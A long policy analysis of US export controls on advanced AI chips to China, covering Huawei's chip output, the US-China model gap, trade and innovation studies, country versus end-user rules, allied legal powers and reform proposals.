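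The effect of the controls is easier to trace here than elsewhere because Epoch AI identifies the parts Huawei lacks. The scarcest is high-bandwidth memory, stacks of memory chips that sit beside the processor and feed it data. Of the 1.5 million chips, about 750,000 use slower memory instead. About 510,000 use foreign high-bandwidth memory that Huawei stockpiled or smugglers supplied, and only about 240,000 use Chinese-made high-bandwidth memory. If Huawei had to rely on the Chinese-made kind alone, its output could stay at around 1 percent of Nvidia's through 2028.

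Restrictions on chipmaking machines also limit Chinese processors. Without the most advanced lithography machines, which print circuits onto silicon, Huawei's manufacturer SMIC can fit only about half as many transistors per unit of area as Taiwan's TSMC. Huawei's best chip in 2026 has roughly half the computing speed of Nvidia's H100, which began shipping in 2022.

H100-equivalents don't account for some of Huawei's strengths, such as its systems that link 384 chips closely together, or for its less mature software, which probably lowers real performance further. Some of the chips that ChinaTalk counts as Chinese-made also contain parts made elsewhere. Investigators who took apart Huawei's leading 2025 model found a processor made by TSMC and memory from South Korea.

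### The gap between Chinese and American models

How far this shortage holds back Chinese models depends on who measures, and how.

| Measure | Period | Chinese models trail by |
|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI, index of many benchmarks | Average since 2023 | 7 months (range 4 to 14) |
| Stanford's AI Index | March 2026 | 2.7 percent |
| CAISI, test of DeepSeek V4 Pro | April 2026 | About 8 months |
| Bloomberg Intelligence | October 2026 | About 3 percent |

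The figures come from Epoch AI, Caixin Global's *US and China Reach Near Parity in AI Model Performance, Report Finds* (2026), CAISI (2026) and China Daily's *China narrowing AI gap with US* (2026). China Daily is a state newspaper, but the number it reports comes from Bloomberg Intelligence, a research firm. Bloomberg Intelligence put the performance gap between US and Chinese models at 15 percent early in the year and 9 percent in May, before a new DeepSeek model narrowed it to 3 percent in September. Stanford had already put it at 2.7 percent in March, so the two are clearly measuring different things.

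By contrast, in the more recent *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind*, Ahmed (2026) wrote on 27 November that Chinese models might fall up to nine months behind, and that export controls and a crackdown on distillation were among the pressures on their developers.

The gap in months also depends on how it is defined. In *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?*, scaling01 points out that developers release models at intervals, so a new Chinese model rarely matches an American one exactly. Suppose a Chinese model scores 150 in July, and American models scored 145 in January and 155 in April. The gap is six months if measured from the weaker American model and three if measured from the stronger one. Drawing a straight line between the two American scores gives a gap of about four and a half months.

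The choice of task matters even more. Kimi K3, which the Chinese developer Moonshot released in July 2026, beat Anthropic's Fable 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in one set of web-programming tests, according to Axios' *China just erased America's AI lead* (2026). But when government testers had it attack a simulated company network, a task with 32 steps, it got to step 17 on average, while the best American models got to between 28 and 29, according to the *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026). The second test is more relevant to a control with a military aim.

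### Why the gap is a poor test of the controls

Even a perfect measure of the gap would not show whether the controls worked, because the gap also depends on factors that chip rules do not affect.

Distillation, or training on the answers of a rival's model, can narrow a developer's lag even when export controls restrict it just as much as before. Suppose, using invented numbers, that better methods halve the computing power needed for a given result every eight months, and that everyone learns these methods at once. A developer with a quarter of its rival's computing power needs two halvings to catch up, so it trails by 16 months. If distillation also halves the computing power it needs, the gap shrinks to eight months without any additional chips.

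Distillation may partly explain Kimi K3's performance. Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, accused Moonshot, Kimi's developer, of distilling from Anthropic's models, and The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* notes that Kimi's uneven results fit the accusation. A model that learned from another's answers could do well on common tasks and worse where it had few answers to copy. The results would also fit if Moonshot had put less effort into hacking skills.

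Open publication also affects the gap between American and Chinese AI. Chinese companies release many of their best models for anyone to download and build on, so one Chinese developer's progress quickly helps the others. American developers can study these models too, which could help them stay ahead.

A company short of chips may still produce an excellent model by putting most of its computing power into it, but then have too little left to run experiments or serve customers. Understanding AI's *A big lesson of my China visit* concluded, based on visits to several Chinese developers, that compute shortages were holding back Chinese AI. It cited an estimate that OpenAI alone has about as much computing power as the whole Chinese industry. The six leading Chinese AI companies earn about a tenth of the combined AI revenue of OpenAI and Anthropic, according to Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI*,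 though lower prices and a different market could explain much of the gap.

The size of the gap between American and Chinese AI does not prove whether the controls failed or succeeded. A large gap could also come from American companies' greater investment and longer head start.

### What happened to trade

The most careful study of trade is *Throwing sand in the chips* (Bonnet, Ciani and Zaurino, 2026), a working paper from the European Commission's research centre. It uses monthly data from January 2017 to August 2024 on exports of 32 types of semiconductor goods from the United States, the European Union, Japan, South Korea, Taiwan, Singapore and Malaysia.

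The study covers four rounds of American controls between 2020 and 2023 and leaves out Entity List additions, so it is mainly about country rules, although the first round, in June 2020, concerned military end use.

Its method, *triple differences*, simultaneously compares restricted goods with unrestricted ones, China with other destinations, and the months before a control with the months after.

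effect = (change in restricted goods − change in unrestricted goods, to China) − (the same difference, to other countries)

Suppose exports of restricted chips to China fall by 30 percent and exports of unrestricted goods to China fall by 10 percent, while both grow equally fast elsewhere. By this method, the control accounts for roughly 20 percentage points of the fall in chip exports, because the other 10 would presumably have happened anyway.

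| Exports to China | Estimated effect of the controls |
|---|---|
| US chips | Down 21.6 percent |
| US chipmaking equipment | No statistically significant change |
| Other exporters' chips | No statistically significant change overall |
| Other exporters' equipment | Up 66.2 percent |
| EU equipment | Up 139 percent |
| Japanese equipment | Up 65 percent |
| Taiwanese chips | Down 25.8 percent |

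The estimated fall in American chip exports is only weakly statistically significant in the main calculation. When the calculation includes only trade that continued, the estimated fall is 36 percent, with greater statistical confidence.

Bonnet and colleagues conclude that the controls had a large unintended effect, as China bought equipment from other countries instead. But the study found no clear fall in American equipment exports, which would be expected if Chinese factories had simply switched suppliers. China seems to have bought more equipment altogether. Some of that was probably a rush to buy before the Netherlands and Japan introduced their own restrictions, so later purchases may have fallen. Chinese subsidies for new chip factories could also have raised demand for the same machines. When the researchers allowed for broader shifts in demand for related products, their estimate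 of the increase fell from 66 percent to about 37 percent.

The study is also less informative about AI chips than its title suggests. Its customs categories mix advanced AI processors with ordinary ones, and the Taiwanese figure may include part of the effect on Nvidia, since most of Nvidia's chips ship from Taiwan.

### What the controls cost chip companies

Schumacher's study for CSIS, *Did U.S. Semiconductor Export Controls Harm Innovation?*, looked at the 30 companies in a leading index of semiconductor shares in September 2024. He judged whether the 2019 restrictions on Huawei or the October 2022 rule had affected each company from what it said in calls with investors. He then compared total research spending in the two years before and after each measure.

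| Measure | Growth in research spending, affected companies | Growth, other companies |
|---|---|---|
| Huawei's listing, 2019 | About 30 percent | About 30 percent |
| China chip rule, October 2022 | 68 percent | 27 percent |

Patent filings rose after the Huawei listing too, by 21 percent at affected companies and 12 percent at the others. Patents from after 2022 were not yet public.

The companies that the 2022 rule affected were largely those selling to AI data centers, and demand from those data centers took off in the same months. Schumacher himself says this demand may explain why the companies innovated more, so the result doesn't establish that losing Chinese customers was the cause. Nvidia might have spent even more on research if it could also have sold its best chips to China. Schumacher also chose the companies from an index at the end of the period, which could have excluded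 any that dropped out because the controls had badly damaged them.

Other research has found that export controls harm American suppliers. Crosignani and colleagues, whose work Bonnet and colleagues summarise, found that when Chinese customers became subject to controls, their American suppliers were more likely to end the relationship, and the suppliers' profits, market value and employment suffered. A related analysis from the Federal Reserve Bank of New York, cited by CSIS, covers controls in all industries since 1997 and also found that banks lent less to affected suppliers. Another study summarised by Bonnet and colleagues found that American suppliers of restricted goods innovated less, while targeted Chinese companies that had relied on American imports innovated more.

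The findings are compatible because a supplier can grow quickly and still do worse than it would have without a control. The AI boom was large enough to hide a loss that would be obvious in a slower industry. CSIS's figures for the 2022 rule also cover only research spending, which companies may protect when profits fall.

This research does not establish whether country rules or end-user rules cost more. Much of the evidence on suppliers concerns restrictions on particular customers, which the European trade study excludes. The studies also measure different outcomes, so a 21.6 percent fall in exports cannot be compared with a fall in profits.

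Lost sales matter less when a company can sell everything it makes. In early March 2026, after producing about 250,000 new H200s, Nvidia reportedly stopped making more while it waited for Beijing to approve imports. IFP reports that Nvidia used the capacity to make its next generation of chips for American demand. When supply is this limited, blocking a sale to China largely changes who gets the chip. CNAS (2026) likewise argues that each chip exported to China is one fewer for American companies and allies. This argument would no longer hold if supply caught up with demand.

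### Do controls speed up Chinese self-reliance?

Critics say the controls push China to build an industry that will eventually replace American suppliers. The timing gives this some support. Hugging Face's *On the Shifting Global Compute Landscape* observes that the rollout of Chinese chips seemed to accelerate as the controls tightened, and that developers now adapt more models to Chinese hardware. The finding that targeted Chinese companies innovated more is better evidence because it compares companies rather than relying on timing alone.

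But China wanted its own chip industry long before October 2022. Bonnet and colleagues point to its national plan for integrated circuits and to the Made in China 2025 industrial programme. King's College London's *Will China win the AI race?* also cites the 2017 national AI plan, which aimed to make China the world leader by 2030. Beijing has also pushed companies towards Chinese chips even when Washington was willing to allow sales of American ones. Windows Central's *They're nanoseconds behind us* reports that in September 2025 China's internet regulator told large technology companies not to buy an Nvidia chip made for the Chinese market.

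Removing Nvidia's best chips from the market gives Huawei the customers that plans and subsidies alone cannot, because developers who would have preferred Nvidia have to buy Chinese chips instead.

The controls also make it harder for Huawei to serve those buyers. Restrictions on finished chips raise demand for Chinese ones, while restrictions on memory and machinery limit how many China can produce. Switching to Huawei chips also delayed the training of DeepSeek's next model, according to SemiAnalysis' *Huawei Ascend Production Ramp*. Given Huawei's output, the limits on supply seem to outweigh the added demand for now. McGuire argues on similar grounds in *China's AI Chip Deficit* that the controls should stay. That conclusion depends on the time horizon, because a policy can hold back production until 2030 and still leave China with a stronger industry in 2040.

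Several kinds of evidence could separate the effect of the controls from that of the older plans:

- **Products.** If the plans explain the growth, production of restricted types of chip should have sped up about as much as production of unrestricted types with similar subsidies. Faster growth in the restricted types would suggest that the controls contributed.
- **Budgets.** Spending that Beijing had committed before October 2022 cannot be a response to that month's rule. Money that officials moved to AI chips afterwards might be.
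- **Companies.** Developers that had depended heavily on Nvidia should have switched to Chinese chips more than similar developers that had not.
- **Reversals.** When Washington makes a chip available again, orders for its Chinese rivals should fall if the controls were driving them.

The United States lifted its restriction on the H20 in July 2025, three months after imposing it, which could have been a test of the last kind. But China then restricted H20 imports itself, as Epoch AI notes, which spoiled the test. China's restriction also complicates every counterfactual about self-reliance, because removing the American controls would not necessarily bring back an open market.

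### Separating country rules from end-user rules

The November 2026 rule gives researchers a better opportunity to compare country and end-user restrictions because it contains both. Its five-country licence requirement applies by country, while its remote-access requirement depends on who a data center's customers are.

The obvious study design compares the five countries with similar unlisted ones, such as India, the Philippines, Chile and Mexico, before and after the rule. Since remote access is restricted in both groups, any difference in how they change should be due to the country rule. This assumes that the two groups would otherwise have followed the same trend. They may not have, because BIS picked the five countries where it thought diversion was unusually high. Malaysia also has far more Chinese cloud business than most unlisted countries, so the remote-access requirement probably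 affects it more.

Another assumption is that the rule will not affect the comparison countries, but it probably will, since both smugglers and lawful buyers can move. In this invented example, chip imports would have grown from 100 to 110 in each group without the rule, but 30 units move from listed to unlisted countries.

| | Before | After, without the rule | After, with the rule |
|---|---|---|---|
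| Listed countries | 100 | 110 | 80 |
| Unlisted countries | 100 | 110 | 140 |

Suppose imports would have risen by 10 in both listed and unlisted countries without the rule, but the rule shifts 30 from the listed countries to the others. Imports then fall by 20 in the listed countries and rise by 40 in the others, so a simple comparison puts the effect at −60, even though the rule reduced imports in the listed countries by only 30 and left the total unchanged. Researchers would therefore have to check for sudden increases in unlisted countries, especially nearby ones, before trusting the result.

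With only five listed countries, one large project in Malaysia could also dominate the results. One remedy is to build a weighted mix of unlisted countries whose imports closely tracked Malaysia's before the rule, and use it to estimate what Malaysia would have imported without the rule.

Total imports are also a poor outcome to study, because they would fall if BIS were merely slow to process licences for banks and universities. The mismatch between Chinese and Malaysian customs records is closer to what the rule is meant to reduce.

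A comparison inside Malaysia avoids some of these problems. American-owned data centers there can avoid the country licence but not the remote-access requirement. If their chip purchases keep growing while those of other operators slow down, the country rule is the likely reason. The comparison assumes that both kinds of operator would otherwise have grown at similar rates. It is also unreliable if customers leave Malaysian operators for American ones, since the loss to one group would be a gain to the other. Researchers would need the reports and licence records that BIS holds.

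Researchers could study the remote-access requirement by comparing data centers that supplied Chinese companies with slightly more than 12 million TPP before the rule against those that supplied slightly less. Sizes from after the rule would be misleading because operators can choose to stay just under the limit. A cluster of new contracts just under the limit, at around 750 H100s, would itself be useful evidence of avoidance.

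If the Affiliates Rule returns in January 2027, researchers could run a similar test of a control on buyers. They could compare companies 51 percent owned by listed parties with companies 49 percent owned by them, since the two groups may be alike in most other ways. The difference in the companies' purchases of American goods would show the restriction's effect, provided that owners have not sold a few shares to fall below the ownership threshold. Using shareholdings from before September 2025 would help rule that out.

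These designs would estimate each rule's effect on its own targets. To compare country rules with end-user rules, researchers would also have to measure the same two outcomes for both: how much less computing power reached the users the government was worried about, and how much lawful trade was lost. Customs data can help measure the lost trade, but measuring the reduction in computing power requires data centers to report who uses their chips.

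## How country rules and end-user rules compare

No study has measured country rules and end-user rules by the same outcomes, so a comparison has to rely on how each has worked in practice, and most of the cases combine the two.

| Case | Information needed | Honest buyers burdened | Ways round it | Diplomatic cost | Speed of revision |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Supercomputer tiers, 1996 | Destination and, in Tier 3, the buyer's military ties | Few at first, then about 16 notices a week | False end uses, resellers, clusters | China restricted inspections | Five increases in the limit in six years |
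| Entity List and Affiliates Rule | The buyer's name, then its owners | Customers whose owners are hard to trace | New subsidiaries, minority stakes | Chinese rare-earth controls ten days after the Affiliates Rule | Affiliates Rule suspended after six weeks |
| China chip rule, 2022 | The chip's performance and destination | Every civilian buyer of the best chips in China | Redesigned chips, third countries, rental | Chinese mineral export ban after a 2024 update | First rewritten after a year |
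| Worldwide tiers, 2025 (never enforced) | Destination, headquarters, running totals | Buyers sharing a cap in each of more than 140 countries | Shell companies placing small orders | Complaints from the EU, India and Israel | Dropped after four months, removed after 22 |
| H200 licensing, 2026 | The buyer's military ties and remote customers | Civilian buyers in China | False statements, older chips freed for the army | Beijing held back imports | Under six weeks from announcement to rule |
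| Order on Anthropic's models, June 2026 | Each user's nationality | Every customer | False identities, had access continued | Protests from Britain, France and the EU | Withdrawn after 18 days |
| November 2026 rule | Destination in five countries, tenants' headquarters everywhere | Banks, universities and cloud companies in the five | Unlisted countries, unlinked data centers | Friction with Malaysia and Singapore | In force on publication |

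### Information and honest buyers

Officials need little information to tell whether a country rule requires a licence, because the destination is on the shipping papers. To decide whether to grant the licence, American officials also consider the end user and the end use, as CSIS notes. They can skip most of that work only if they intend to refuse almost everyone, as they did for advanced chips going to China from 2022. When the Bureau of Industry and Security began judging H200 applications case by case, it kept the country rule but had to assess the same things as under an end-user rule, including who would use the chips remotely.

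Whether a rule applies by country or by end user mainly determines who investigates the buyer first. Under a country rule, officials with access to intelligence do, while under an end-user rule the seller does, using a public list, some company records and whatever the customer says.

Legitimate buyers experience the difference between country rules and end-user rules as a delay. Ng (2026), in *S’pore studying US chip export restrictions, seeking ‘trusted access’ for legitimate businesses*, reported that Singapore's digital minister, Josephine Teo, was already seeking "trusted access" for legitimate businesses on 17 November 2026. Such access would add a test of the buyer to a country rule, as the exemption for American-owned companies already does. Singapore can cite the Bureau of Industry and Security's statement that it wants the world to adopt American technology for legitimate commercial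 purposes.

End-user rules spare most buyers that wait, but licensing statistics leave out the honest customers whom cautious sellers turn away.

### Evasion

The best evidence that end-user rules can fail comes from CSIS's account of the years before October 2022. In February 2015 the Commerce Department stopped Intel from selling processors to four Chinese organisations working on Tianhe-2, a supercomputer that supported nuclear weapons research. From then on, the department generally kept advanced chips from customers who worked with China's military but let other Chinese customers buy them. Shell companies bought chips and passed them to the military. A 2022 study by Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology found that American companies had designed most of the advanced chips that the Chinese military bought.

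The October 2022 rule addressed this by covering every buyer in China, so officials no longer had to tell shell companies from real ones. But the earlier failure does not show how much better the country rule works. Chinese universities with defence ties were still buying restricted chips as late as January 2026.

Companies can also get round a country rule by moving production into the country it targets. In July 2019 Japan began requiring individual licences to export hydrogen fluoride, fluorinated polyimide and related chemicals to South Korea. According to a World Bank analysis cited by CSIS, Japanese companies moved production to their subsidiaries in South Korea. This was legal because Japan has no equivalent of the American foreign direct product rule.

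### Diplomacy and speed

Putting a country on a list is a public judgement about that country. Singapore responded to the November rule by calling itself "a trusted international business hub" (Ang, 2026, *Singapore defends status as a ‘trusted business hub’*). It added that it did not condone companies using their association with Singapore to get round other countries' laws.

A rule can cause offence without naming a country. Chinese officials protested against the Dutch controls on chipmaking equipment of January 2025, although the controls did not mention China. The Affiliates Rule did not single out China either, yet DIGITIMES's *US-China trade truce gains breathing room* (2026) links the rule's longer suspension to the truce between the United States and China. Xinhua reported that China's commerce ministry described its suspension of controls on 16 American entities as part of implementing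 what the two countries agreed in their eighth round of trade talks.

China's retaliation in December 2024 is harder to attribute to one kind of rule. On 2 December, BIS restricted high-bandwidth memory and added 140 companies to the Entity List. The next day, China banned exports of gallium, germanium, antimony and other minerals to the United States. Because the American package included both country and end-user rules, we cannot tell from the ban which kind Beijing objected to more. Across all the cases, China's reactions seem to depend more on how much Chinese business a rule threatens than on whether the rule targets a country or an end user.

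The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) can revise either kind of rule quickly, but end-user rules need revising more often. BIS took a year to rewrite its 2022 chip thresholds, whereas a list of companies can go out of date whenever one of them sets up a new subsidiary.

Frequent changes also have a drawback. Chatham House's *AI export controls are not the best bargaining chip* (2026), a commentary from a London think tank, argues that Washington's "inconsistent and mercurial" recent policy makes planning difficult for countries in the supply chain, such as the Netherlands, Taiwan and Japan. American exporters had the same difficulty with the headquarters test, whose status was unclear until the Bureau of Industry and Security confirmed it in May 2026.

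### An invented example with 1,000 orders

Suppose buyers in one country place 1,000 orders for advanced chips, and 20 of the orders come from fronts for forbidden buyers. These figures are invented.

Under a country rule, officials review every order, stopping 60 percent of front companies and refusing 5 percent of honest buyers. Under an end-user screen, sellers check their customers, stopping 40 percent of front companies and refusing 2 percent of honest buyers.

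| | Fronts stopped | Fronts let through | Honest buyers refused |
|---|---|---|---|
| Country rule | 12 | 8 | 49 |
| End-user screen | 8 | 12 | About 20 |

The country rule stops four more fronts but blocks about 29 more honest buyers, or roughly seven for each extra front. It also delays the 931 honest buyers whose orders it approves. The rule could still be worthwhile if a typical front orders thousands of chips and a typical honest buyer orders a few dozen.

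Now suppose that some of the fronts move to an unlisted country, where nothing stops them. If *m* is the share that moves, the number that get through is:

20*m* + 8(1 − *m*) = 8 + 12*m*

When *m* is more than a third, this exceeds 12, so the country rule lets through more fronts than the end-user screen. If half of them move, 14 get through under the country rule. Moving can be inexpensive. Burga writes in *Conditional Export Controls on AI Chips* that smugglers can set up a shell company online in hours or days for as little as a few thousand dollars.

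End-user screening is also weaker because shell companies are cheap to set up. A front that one seller refuses can register under a new name and try another seller. If each of the eight stopped fronts tries once more, with the same 60 percent chance of success, about five get through, raising the total from 12 to about 17 of the 20.

Fronts can reapply under the country rule too. If each front that stays in the country gets a second attempt with the same odds, about 13 get through when none moves. The country rule then does worse than the screen only if more than five-ninths of the fronts move. Second attempts should be harder under a country rule, because officials see all the applications and may notice that a month-old company wants the same servers at the same warehouse. Separate sellers usually don't see one another's refusals. Re-registering helps little where officials refuse nearly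 everyone, as with Blackwell chips for China.

A government can also use both checks and apply the end-user screen worldwide. If each check catches fronts independently, and no one gets a second attempt, about five fronts get through when they all stay and 12 when they all move. The combination therefore never lets through more fronts than the screen alone, but it refuses about 68 honest buyers. American rules have worked roughly this way since November 2026, because the Entity List and the headquarters test apply everywhere and the five-country requirement adds a further check. In practice, though, the same forged documents might get past both checks.

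The example depends on rates that nobody has measured. The most useful ones to measure would be the share of front companies that move and the share that reappear under another name.

### What allies can enforce

Most American allies have fewer options than the United States. In March 2025, CSIS compared the allies' legal powers to control listed goods, end users, end uses and services. A control on services covers help such as maintaining a machine, even if no controlled goods change hands. In the table, WMD stands for weapons of mass destruction.

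| | Listed goods | End users | End uses | Services |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| United States | Own lists, for particular countries if it chooses | Entity List | WMD, military uses, advanced chipmaking in China | WMD, interpreted to include advanced chipmaking in China |
| European Union | Common list, to which members can add items nationally | None, except through sanctions | WMD, some military uses, cyber-surveillance | WMD, some military uses |
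| Japan | International lists and its own additions | Parties linked to WMD or certain military uses | WMD, some military uses | WMD |
| South Korea | International lists, and possibly items agreed by smaller groups | Parties under UN sanctions | WMD | WMD |
| Taiwan | Own lists, with some chipmaking equipment controlled for China | Own list of restricted parties | WMD | None under its export control law |
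| China | Own list, for particular countries if it chooses | Control List | Any use that could endanger its security or interests | The same |

A US ally can require a licence for a type of machine and refuse the licence when the buyer looks dangerous, but it usually cannot stop a company from selling ordinary spare parts to a particular Chinese chipmaker. Kevin Wolf, a former US export control official, told the Senate in 2023 that Dutch and Japanese companies would still be able to sell China items and services that their American competitors could not.

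The Dutch government calls its policy "country-neutral". A listed machine needs a licence, and officials consider the product, its use, the end user and the destination together. This approach is closer to a risk-based control than most American chip rules are, but it covers only listed machines.

CSIS argues that allies should adopt rules covering all of China, because shell companies could get around their controls as they got around the American ones before 2022. But allies would lose civilian sales, and China might retaliate. German officials also told CSIS that restrictions on a particular country have to be imposed as sanctions, which require unanimity among EU governments.

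Still, the law may be less of an obstacle than allies suggest. Allied officials told CSIS that after Russia invaded Ukraine, their governments used existing powers to impose restrictions they had thought would need new laws. South Korea, by contrast, amended its law in August 2024 in a way that might let it control items outside the traditional international agreements, but by March 2025 it had not joined Japan and the Netherlands in placing such controls on advanced chip technology.

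The United States has sometimes extended its own law to cover such gaps. In December 2024 it applied the foreign direct product rule to South Korean chipmaking equipment and high-bandwidth memory, with a possible exemption if South Korea adopted equivalent controls. Such an exemption depends on a country's laws, so a government can free its exporters from American licensing by controlling their exports itself.

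Allies can be slow even when they agree. Japan and the Netherlands announced equipment controls in March 2023, but the controls took effect only in July and September. China imported $5 billion of chipmaking equipment that June and July, up from $2.9 billion in the same months of 2022, according to a Financial Times analysis that CSIS cites. Allies also spend less on enforcement. BIS's budget of $222.4 million for fiscal year 2024 was almost twice what Germany planned to give its export control office in 2025.

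### The European Union's mix

The American rule of 2022 started from a list of adversaries, while the EU's 2021 Dual-Use Regulation starts from a list of trusted countries. Its general authorisation EU001 lets exporters send most goods on the common list to nine partners without an individual licence: the United States, the United Kingdom, Canada, Japan, Australia, New Zealand, Norway, Switzerland and Iceland. Other general authorisations cover narrower sets of goods and destinations.

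The regulation also has end-use rules, which can apply to goods that are not on any list. They cover weapons of mass destruction, military use in countries under an arms embargo, and cyber-surveillance. An exporter that knows of a forbidden military or weapons use cannot rely on the general authorisation, even when exporting to a trusted country.

A Finnish company that makes a measuring instrument covered by EU001 can ship it to Toronto under that general authorisation. To ship it to Kuala Lumpur or Shanghai, the company would normally need a licence from the Finnish authorities, who can treat the two applications very differently. If the instrument were on no control list, the company could generally ship it to any of the three cities unless an end-use rule applied.

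This arrangement spares trade with close partners and does not publicly name China as a threat. Its weakness is that each national government decides on its own licences. A government could approve every application it receives, and the EU itself does not process applications, investigate violations or prosecute anyone.

Article 9 of the regulation also lets member states control unlisted goods for reasons of public security or human rights. The Netherlands, Spain, France, Germany and Italy introduced national controls in the two years before the CSIS study. The EU publishes these national lists, but according to CSIS, governments consult one another too little to coordinate them well. An item on the Dutch list may therefore need no licence in a member state that has not listed it.

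### Country tiers

Supporters of country tiers say the tiers help spread American AI safely as well as withhold it. *Tougher Export Controls, New License Exceptions Aim to Protect AI*, a summary for exporters, says the Bureau of Industry and Security designed the 2025 tiers to keep advanced AI away from malicious actors while giving places and companies that accepted security measures access to chips and models. The Carnegie Endowment said a worldwide rule would already cover any country smugglers moved to next.

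In the invented example, worldwide tiers would leave no country unlisted, so the country rule keeps its advantage. The case for tiers would be stronger if suspicious chip orders rose in India or Mexico soon after the November 2026 rule, or if governments in a middle tier improved their customs checks to win better terms. It would be weaker if those governments turned to Chinese suppliers.

### End-user screening with auditors

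Avellar and Grunewald argue that a check only has to make evasion more expensive, not impossible. They want accredited auditors to share the work of checking, and they propose an online platform where language models would review export documents.

But companies can deceive inspectors. In the Supermicro case, prosecutors allege that the defendants set up non-working replica servers with manufacturers' labels and serial-number stickers, and that one defendant posed as an assistant from a local law firm. Avellar and Grunewald therefore want inspectors to confirm the identity of the people they meet, check the labels for tampering and make sure the machines run.

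BIS could test this proposal with undercover orders. Its agents would set up shell companies, try to buy servers and record how many sellers and auditors noticed. A high detection rate would be a good argument for relying on screening. If most large schemes involved people inside the seller, as prosecutors allege happened at Supermicro, an auditor whom the seller had chosen and paid would be much harder to trust.

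### Access that depends on security features

Burga, of the Washington think tank Institute for Progress, proposes setting limits based on how well a chip is protected against smuggling and misuse. The proposal builds on the Diffusion Rule's small-order exception. That exception's yearly limit of about 1,700 H100s would have let a single shell company import $42.5 million of hardware.

For buyers in India, Indonesia, Malaysia, the Philippines, Singapore, Thailand and the countries of Groups D:1 and D:4, Burga would cut the limit to 3.2 million TPP, or about 200 H100s. They could still buy up to the old limit if the chips had a "High Security" certificate. To earn one, the manufacturer would have to show BIS two things:

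- The chip lets BIS regularly confirm that it has not gone to a forbidden country, or becomes much less useful for forbidden work, for example because its links to other chips slow down.
- Anyone who wanted to remove the protection would have to spend considerable time or money on each chip.

The aim is to give manufacturers a commercial reason to develop better protection, instead of requiring features that may not be ready. Burga's precedent is a 2016 BIS rule that exempted sensitive data from normal export restrictions if companies encrypted it to a set standard. The large American cloud companies now advertise services that meet the standard. BIS had also begun to take a similar approach to chips by requiring national validated end users to be able to verify that their chips had not left the approved country.

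Burga argued that the proposal carried little risk, because if the certified chips' protection failed, buyers would only return to the limit they already had. That argument no longer holds everywhere, because BIS removed the exception in November 2026. Most buyers in Malaysia now need a licence for even one advanced chip, so allowing certified chips in without a licence would loosen the rules there. In India, where chips generally need no licence, a limit on uncertified chips would tighten the rules.

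Restricting a Chinese company that rents chips in Malaysia would require manufacturers to add features that measure or limit how customers use the chips, and some of these features need years of research. Burga would not offer the arrangement to China or Russia, because a determined state might defeat the protection.

Independent security tests would show whether removing the protection costs more per chip than a smuggler could earn by selling the chip in China. If it does, certification could replace many licence reviews.

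### Fewer chip controls and more on equipment

ITIF's *Overly Stringent Export Controls Chip Away at American AI Leadership* supports keeping advanced AI chips from China's military but calls cutting American companies off from the whole Chinese market "a cure worse than the disease". It argues that these companies need worldwide sales to pay for their next designs, and that each restriction gives Chinese customers another reason to buy from Huawei. ITIF would focus controls instead on chipmaking machines, especially the extreme ultraviolet (EUV) lithography systems needed for the most advanced chips, because it considers the machines much easier to control than the chips.

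There is a good practical case for this. One Dutch company, ASML, makes all the EUV machines, and its customers depend on it for servicing and spare parts. Allies also have the legal power to require export licenses for listed machines, and this is the kind of control they have been most willing to use. ITIF admits that this approach would cost American and allied toolmakers sales, and wants friendly countries to build more factories to make up for the lost sales.

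Some of ITIF's evidence about chips is weak. ITIF calls Nvidia's H20 comparable to the H100, although the H20 has only 15 percent of the H100's total processing performance (TPP). ITIF also cites analysts who expected Huawei's 2025 chips to match the H100, but Huawei's best chip in 2026 has about half the H100's computing speed.

The larger difficulty is keeping chips from China's army if civilian companies there can buy them freely. ITIF would need an end-user rule like the one that failed before October 2022. Equipment controls limit what China can manufacture over several years, but they do not affect servers that Nvidia could deliver next month.

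The case for the proposal would look stronger if Chinese companies bought fewer Huawei chips whenever Nvidia's were available, and if Huawei's production suffered as a result. Beijing's import limits have so far prevented a fair test of this. The case would also look stronger if China remained unable to build its own EUV machines and the Netherlands and Japan kept to the controls.

### Several controls at once

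Chatham House doubts that hardware controls can work alone, because better algorithms let developers do more with fewer chips. It would combine limits on the computing power available for training, restrictions on how people use finished models, and checks on who uses advanced systems through the cloud, which together should be harder to evade than any one of them.

Its main example is DeepSeek, which released a highly competitive model far more cheaply than its American rivals. The example is weaker than it looks because DeepSeek trained its R1 model on H800s, according to CSIS. Its engineers used the chips efficiently, but these were very good chips that the 2022 rule did not cover.

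The proposal also needs governments to apply the same controls, since buyers can use any gap between national systems to evade them. That may be its hardest condition to meet. Chatham House itself advises allied countries to be careful about relying on AI systems they do not control, because American policy has become unpredictable.
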